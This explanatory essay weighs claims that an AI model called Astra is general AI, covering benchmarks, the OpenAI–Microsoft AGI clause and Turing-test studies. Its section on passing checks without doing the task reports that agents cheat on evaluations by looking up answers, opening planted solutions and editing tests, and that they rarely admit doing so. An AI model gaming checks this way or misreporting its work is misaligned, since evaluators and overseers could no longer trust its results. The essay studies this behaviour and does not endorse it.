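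ARC Prize said it would report both results from then on, each clearly labelled. If it published only the adapted result, a company could advertise a near-perfect score even if its model trailed a competitor's under equal conditions.

ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but not general AI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was general AI. It defines general AI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and the games cover only a small part of that. They are closed worlds with fixed goals, whereas a new employee may face colleagues who change their minds and a goal that nobody has stated clearly.

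ARC Prize also believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It so treats solving them as necessary but not sufficient for general AI, and Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent, had not yet met that condition.

### The AGI Society's comparison with other tests

On 10 September the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed since Turing. The table combines the society's findings with other evidence from the same month.

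| Test | What it evaluates | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Conversation like a person's | From earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Creating something its designers cannot explain from its design | From earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Coffee test | Physical skill in a stranger's home | Apparently no trial |
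| Robot student test | Earning a degree | Apparently no trial |
| Employment test | Doing paid jobs | Indirect and mixed |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | Eight of ten varied tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate |

For Turing's imitation game, the Society had to rely on earlier GPT models. Astra would probably do at least as well in conversation, but that is an inference.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test because they thought a machine should have to originate something. A machine passes if it produces something its designers can't explain. The test suits older programs, whose designers could usually trace an output to a rule they had written. The designers of a large neural network often can't explain even a dull sentence that way, so a system could pass without creating anything remarkable.

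The results that the AGI Society lists for Astra cover reasoning, computer use, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which requires a physical body. The Society also cites benchmarks for robots and studies of Waymo's self-driving cars, but other systems produced those results. Adding them to Astra's would create the kind of bundle of separate systems that Nilsson wanted to exclude.

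**The employment test.** The evidence was most clearly negative on this test. Astra ranked well below the position its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had held on GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Live Science reports that Astra also scored lower than Sol in tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The lower scores are stronger evidence than the fall in rank, which can simply mean that competitors have improved. On Artificial Analysis's overall intelligence index, the two models tied at 61.

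Astra was therefore far better than its predecessor at learning unfamiliar games, but no better, or slightly worse, at some ordinary work. A large gain on one benchmark can easily make a model seem to have improved at everything.

### Marcus, Walsh and Johnson reply

Marcus had called Astra impressive when it came out. According to gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he was especially pleased that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had urged AI developers to pursue for nearly a decade. ARC Prize had found that Astra recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used it to plan.

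He objected to Huang's announcement, writing that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and describing the post as an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He is right, whatever Astra can do, because nobody can check a claim without knowing what would count against it.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, offered a rough test when he told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if researchers did not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Researchers will probably find such failures, which would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability. The failures would matter less under a definition that requires only most abilities. Walsh also suspects that no single test will ever be enough, because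 "general" refers to breadth.

Johnson does not believe that Astra is general AI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. She calls this a philosophy-of-science problem "masquerading as a benchmark problem". Her argument works equally well against Brockman and Huang and against anyone who confidently denies their claim, because critics cannot show that Astra falls short without first choosing a definition.

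### The case that general AI already exists

The consultancy Forrester did choose a definition in advance. In August 2025 it described general AI as software that pursues goals by itself across different fields, by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected general AI to arrive in stages and predicted that the first, "competent" stage would come between 2026 and 2030. In September 2026 it judged that Astra had just reached that stage.

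Writing the criteria down a year early was good practice, and few people on either side had done so. But the first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is closer to what most people mean by a capable narrow system than by general AI.

The consultancy's evidence is also weaker than it appears. The consultancy credits Astra with learning new skills, but Astra lost what it learned in a game when the run ended. As evidence that Astra can build tools, the consultancy cites the software libraries Astra wrote while playing. ARC Prize observed these libraries in a third harness, which let the model run its own code, and warns that results from that setup reflect the model and its tools together.

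Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues write a definition of general AI, but he later judged Astra by the ten tasks in his bet. Forrester therefore accuses him of moving the goalposts. The bet came before the definition, however, so it would be fairer to say that Marcus chose the harder of his two standards.

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks had made a more philosophical argument in a *Nature* commentary, concluding that general AI already existed "by reasonable standards". They use a common definition of general AI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but argue that people can recognise clear cases without one. Daily Nous quotes their answers to several objections, and its readers dispute most of those answers.

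| Objection | Chen and colleagues' answer | Readers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not set its own goals | An oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent | Being *generally* intelligent may require forming goals in new situations |
| AI has no body | An alien who communicated only by radio would still count as intelligent | Their definition covers what people can do, and people control bodies |
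| AI needs far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one | The gap is so large that AI may not be learning in the same way |

The disagreement about goals is partly about words, but it has practical consequences. Luna, the agent that managed a shop, knew what to do about an employee who was always late, but only once somebody asked. An oracle, which only answers questions, would have the same trouble running a shop, however intelligent it was.

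The philosopher Daniel Story's reply shows that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about bodies. They could fix this by limiting their definition to work that a person can do at a computer, but "general" would then mean less than it first seems to.

Astra's results have since given some support to both sides of the dispute about learning. Astra mastered new games in fewer actions than people needed, which suggests that a trained model can learn quickly. But it had first been trained on more than 100,000 processors, while a child picks up a new game without any comparable training.

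Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied to such claims in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also in *Nature*. They argue that people are confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. They accept that language models have correctly solved some open mathematical problems, but deny that this amounts to general intelligence.

If Chen and colleagues are right, general AI arrived before Brockman and Huang said it had, because models much weaker than Astra already qualified. It is hard to find a definition under which it arrived in September 2026. Earlier models had already met the looser definitions, and Astra did not yet meet the stricter ones, including the one in OpenAI's charter.

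### The panel that was supposed to decide

Until a few months before the launch, a declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved general AI would have had legal consequences. For years, under its contract with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved general AI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this provision from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

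The charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth billions. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the two companies agreed in 2023 on a financial criterion. OpenAI would have achieved general AI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but the clause referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody might still have had to forecast them. The criterion also doesn't measure general intelligence, since a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system that was very good at selling advertisements.

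In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare when general AI had arrived, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until general AI arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed the declaration or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

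An independent panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration that general AI had arrived, and Microsoft from a late one. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already called a company's own claim to such a milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

However, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that the companies did not say publicly how the panel would define general AI, what criteria it would use or who would sit on it. Marcus and Brundage had settled more of these questions for their $22,000 bet. Without agreed criteria, the outcome could have depended mostly on whom the companies appointed. Chen and Danks, for example, might have confirmed a declaration at once, whereas Marcus and Walsh might have refused to do so for years.

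The panel never had to rule. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said the definition and the procedure were unchanged, but on 27 April they replaced the agreement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI will keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the clause has ended.

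Neither company therefore lost anything from Brockman's announcement four months later. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved general AI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him as saying it had instead become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

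## What a pass or a failure shows, compared across the tests

A pass in some of the proposed tests would be much better evidence of general AI than a pass in others, though no single test could have settled whether Brockman was right in September 2026. The table compares ten of the tests. A specialised system here means one that does the task well but can't do most of the other cognitive work people do.

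| Test | Ground truth | Who judges | Time needed | Can a system memorise the answer? | Could a specialised system pass? | Outside reasons a general system might fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Yes, since the organisers know who is human | Interrogators | Minutes to hours | Partly, by copying how people chat | Yes | It doesn't sound like a person |
| Translating whale calls | Almost none | Biologists | Years | No | Yes, if the calls are simple | Too few recordings, or no language to translate |
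| Conversing with an animal | Only the animal's behaviour | Prize judges | Days to years | No | Yes, if the animal has few calls | The animal has little to communicate |
| Running a codebase for a year | Partial | Customers, engineers and automatic checks | A year | Mostly not | Less likely if the system decides what to build | Failures in other companies' services |
| Einstein test | Yes | Physicists | Years, mostly to build the model | Yes, if later text leaks in | Yes, if it is good at physics | Too little old text to learn from |
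| Open mathematical problem | Yes, with a formal proof | A proof checker | Weeks to search, minutes to check | No | Yes | The problem defeats every person too |
| Coffee test | Yes | The householder | About an hour | No | Yes, after training in many kitchens | Clumsy robot hands |
| Employment test | Partial | Employers | Months or years | Partly | No, if one system must do every job | It has no body |
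| Turning $100,000 into $1 million | Yes, the bank balance | An auditor | Months | No | Yes | Bad luck |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | For some tasks | A panel | Months | Partly | Unlikely | Some tasks defeat almost everyone |

The tests with the clearest results are mostly ones that a specialised system could pass, probably because a task that is easy to score is often easy to train for. Developers can let a system attempt the task many times and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check.

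### How much a result should change someone's mind

Suppose someone is 20 per cent confident that a system is general. They think a general system would pass a certain test with probability 0.6 and a specialised one with probability 0.2. If the system passes, Bayes' theorem gives

P(general | pass) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

If it fails,

P(general | failure) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.72 ≈ 11%

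In the same calculation with 100 systems, 20 are general. Twelve of those pass, as do 16 of the 80 specialised systems. So 12 of the 28 systems that pass, or 43 per cent, are general.

The next table applies this to other tests, always starting from 20 per cent. The inputs are illustrative, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Test | A general system passes | A specialised system passes | Probability of general AI after a pass | After a failure |
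|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Translating whale conversation | 5% | 3% | 29% | 20% |
| Codebase for a year, bug reports only | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| Codebase for a year, with human approval | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |

The whale test is the hardest of these and the least informative. Even a general system would probably fail, because the recordings may not contain enough information, so a failure barely changes the probability that the system is general. A pass does not raise that probability much either, because a specialised translator would be nearly as likely to succeed. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how much more likely a general system was to pass than a specialised one, and a very difficult task can be equally difficult for both.

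People who favour the whale test would dispute the 3 per cent. If they think only general AI could translate whale communication, they might put the figure at 0.1 per cent, and a pass would then raise the probability to 93 per cent. Their case therefore depends almost entirely on a figure that nobody has measured.

A pass on the codebase test is stronger evidence of general AI because the job includes so many kinds of decision. Letting a person approve each change weakens that evidence, because it makes a pass more likely for both general and specialised systems, but especially for specialised ones.

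Organisers could estimate how often weaker systems pass by trying some of them on the same task. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes this point about an OpenAI result from earlier in 2026. An unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be the same distance apart. Many people took this as a sign that the model was far more capable than its predecessors, but a mathematician then got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, because the person writing the prompt already knows that the conjecture is false. Even so, a success can't be attributed to a new model's abilities without checking what the old one could do.

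Passing several tests is better evidence than passing one, provided the tests are different enough. If a system passed two tests like the one in the first example, and the results were independent, the probability would rise from 20 to 69 per cent. Solving an open mathematical problem and rediscovering relativity would not be independent, because a system built for mathematics would have an advantage in both.

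Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, suggests testing AI on two very different secret benchmarks, such as dull office work and new video games, to see whether it improves at both together. He concedes that a company might happen to have trained its model on something similar to one of them. His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubts that skill at an unfamiliar game would show much about how a system would do as an office temp. Astra's September results suggest he is right to be cautious, since it improved enormously at games but hardly at all at office tasks.

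### How many successes are enough

A single pass also leaves open how often the system would succeed if it tried again. If a system succeeds in all of *n* independent trials, the result supports, at 95 per cent confidence, only a success rate above

0.05^(1/*n*)

because a system with exactly that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect run.

| Result | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
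|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | Above 5% |
| 5 out of 5 | Above 55% |
| 19 out of 20 | Above 78% |
| 20 out of 20 | Above 86% |
| 59 out of 59 | Above 95% |
| 299 out of 299 | Above 99% |

The calculation assumes the trials are a fair sample. Twenty kitchens in one new block of flats would be much weaker evidence than twenty chosen at random from a whole country.

One success is reasonable evidence that a system can make a discovery, but very poor evidence that it can hold a job. A system would only have to prove the Riemann hypothesis once for the proof to be valuable, but a dentist who relies on booking software needs it to work every day.

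### Passing the check without doing the task

These calculations assume that a system that passes has done the task. AI agents often satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task, for example by looking up the answer. Models often learn to do this in training, when developers reward them for passing a check whether or not they did the work, according to the AI security company Gray Swan in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

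In December 2026, Gray Swan published how often models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, the highest rate reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Even a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent adds up over a long test. If an agent makes 1,000 changes to a codebase in a year and 100 of them offer a chance to cheat, its probability of cheating at least once is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. At a rate of 4.1 per cent, the probability is over 98 per cent.

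*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating also varies with the kind of work. It gave nine agents difficult assignments, each with an opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent had to use the contents of a photograph to work out where it was taken, while a file on the same computer contained the coordinates. Trying to read the file counted as cheating, but noticing it did not. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. The table covers four of the ten categories.

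| Kind of work | What counted as cheating | Lowest rate | Median | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical research | Opening a planted proof | 52% | 90% | 98% |
| Knowledge work | Reading or copying a competitor's work | 0% | 55% | 100% |
| Board games | Getting moves from a chess or Go program | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Software engineering | Looking for the existing fix | 0% | 10% | 68% |

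The Einstein test is the most exposed to this, because the answer is already published and a system with internet access could find it in seconds. An open mathematical problem is much safer, despite the high rates for mathematics, because there is no published proof to copy and a proof checker can reject a false one.

The employment test is vulnerable to cheating because clients often judge work by how it looks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that an agent doing freelance work might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A client who wanted a picture might never notice, but one who needed the 3D model couldn't use the result.

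The codebase test is open to cheating mainly because it lasts so long. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the program. An AI judge caught the clear cases very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

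Organisers can't rely on a system to tell them whether it cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat sometimes, and that models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Warnings don't reliably prevent cheating either. Phan and colleagues found that telling agents to do their own work could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one such reminder. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

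Cutting off access to the answers is more dependable. The US standards agency NIST describes how Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the website that hosted many of the answers, scores fell by about 15 per cent. But a year-long software test or a test of running an online business needs internet access, so the organisers would have to keep complete records and have people examine them.

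Undetected cheating makes a pass weaker evidence of general AI, even if most systems don't cheat. In the codebase example, a pass raised the probability of general AI from 20 to 71 per cent. If a fifth of the systems that would otherwise fail cheated and passed, a pass would raise it to only 38 per cent.

### What recent Turing tests measured

Turing's game is the best example of a test that AI has passed without settling whether it is generally intelligent. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one they thought was human. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of games, significantly more often than they chose the real person.

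GPT-4.5 achieved that result when told to play a particular human character. Without those instructions, it won only 36 per cent of games, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. GPT-4o, also without them, won about 21 per cent, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA at almost everything else, so the test was not measuring general ability. Benjamin Bergen thinks it increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since the successful models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

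In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) set no time limit and got the opposite result. Only one participant mistook the model for a person, and Temtsin suggested that short conversations might explain the earlier passes. But models also passed two longer tests, the San Diego team's 15-minute version and a Finnish study with no time limit, in which games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran that study in Finnish and expected the model to fail, because it had presumably been trained on much less Finnish than English. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for seeming human, and added only a rule about the length of its answers. Bergen had said that models could appear human but were not as good at working out how to do it, yet this newer model apparently did both.

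The judges made 17 correct final decisions and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in three games. They often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and were wrong more often than right when they relied on language. Questions about the known weaknesses of language models worked better. A pass therefore depends partly on the judges' skill, and the same model might fail against judges who knew what to ask.

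Segersven and Henttonen's pass criterion is also flawed because it required only that the judges' accuracy not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve in a small study than a large one. The results of their 36 games are also compatible with a true accuracy at which judges would typically get about 23 right and 10 wrong. A better criterion would require enough games to rule out, say, an accuracy above 55 per cent, which would take about 270 games even if the judges got exactly half right.

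In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) propose a harder version in which the machine has to imitate a particular person to that person's friends. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's messages. In 7 of 10 rounds, interrogators chose the system over a friend who was also imitating the researcher, but they chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Wellyanto and colleagues note that neither result differs significantly from chance. The 7 out of 10 is compatible with any true rate from about 35 to 93 per cent, so its closeness to GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is weak evidence that the two perform similarly.

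### Whether critics keep moving the standard

People who think AI deserves more credit see such proposals as part of a pattern. Critics asked for something harder after machines beat the world chess champion, and again after they passed the Turing test. Hofstadter attributes this to people wanting to keep humans distinct. A friend of Béchard's argues in Scientific American that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence, or even superhuman.

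He is probably right about the first impressions of people in 1995, but they might have changed their minds after a few months, once they had seen what the systems could not do. They would then have learned something about the systems and perhaps about their own test.

The other side argues that each success showed that the task needed less than people had thought. Deep Blue won at chess, which had seemed to need judgement and planning, by searching an enormous number of positions. On this view, critics who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence were correcting a mistake.

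Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and accuse their opponents of lowering the standard by redefining general AI as high benchmark scores or economic value. They argue that it originally meant flexible competence in many environments, including new ones. They compare language models with pigeons that learned in a 1964 experiment to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason as people do.

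The argument resumed in November 2026, when Elon Musk declared after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). One reader answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. LeCun's example gives good reason to doubt that AI can do everything people can, but it doesn't diminish the proof.

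Some mathematicians doubted the achievement itself. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics asks "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had already argued in September, in *After Math*, that even a formally certified answer to the Navier–Stokes problem is not a solution until people can understand and use the proof. Mathematicians made a similar complaint in 1976, when a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* proposes that mathematicians should now earn credit less for producing proofs and more for judging which results matter.

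A new standard is fair if the critic can name an ability that the old task was supposed to require and show that the winner lacks it. This was easy with Deep Blue and still possible with GPT-4.5, which usually lost unless somebody told it how to seem human. It is much harder with the models of late 2026, which can prove theorems, write software and learn new games. Critics can still point to driving, or to the ability to choose a good research question. Hassabis has a stronger case than most critics because he said, before any of the proofs, that solving a famous problem would not be enough.

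### What benchmarks show when none can settle the question

Burnham thinks chess failed as a sign of general AI but that other old milestones have been better signs. One example is Winograd schemas, sentences with ambiguous pronouns, which were one of the four tasks in Metaculus's weak question. Machines solved them without becoming general, but around the same time people became able to talk to a computer in ordinary language, which was an important change.

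He argues that a benchmark remains useful even if AI gets full marks on the day it comes out, because people then know what the system can do rather than just having an impression. We can safely conclude from a high score that the system can do other tasks of the same kind. A model that answers difficult, self-contained science questions will answer more of them, but may be of little help in running a laboratory.

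People often conclude more from a test result than it shows. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to affect the economy far more than such systems did. He suspects that the complexity of long, real tasks is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. He also finds the term AGI not very useful and would rather measure the specific abilities that matter most.

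The Remote Labor Index gives agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and human graders decide whether the client would probably have accepted the result. In autumn 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By October 2026 the best models succeeded on about a fifth, which is very fast progress, although clients would probably have rejected the rest.
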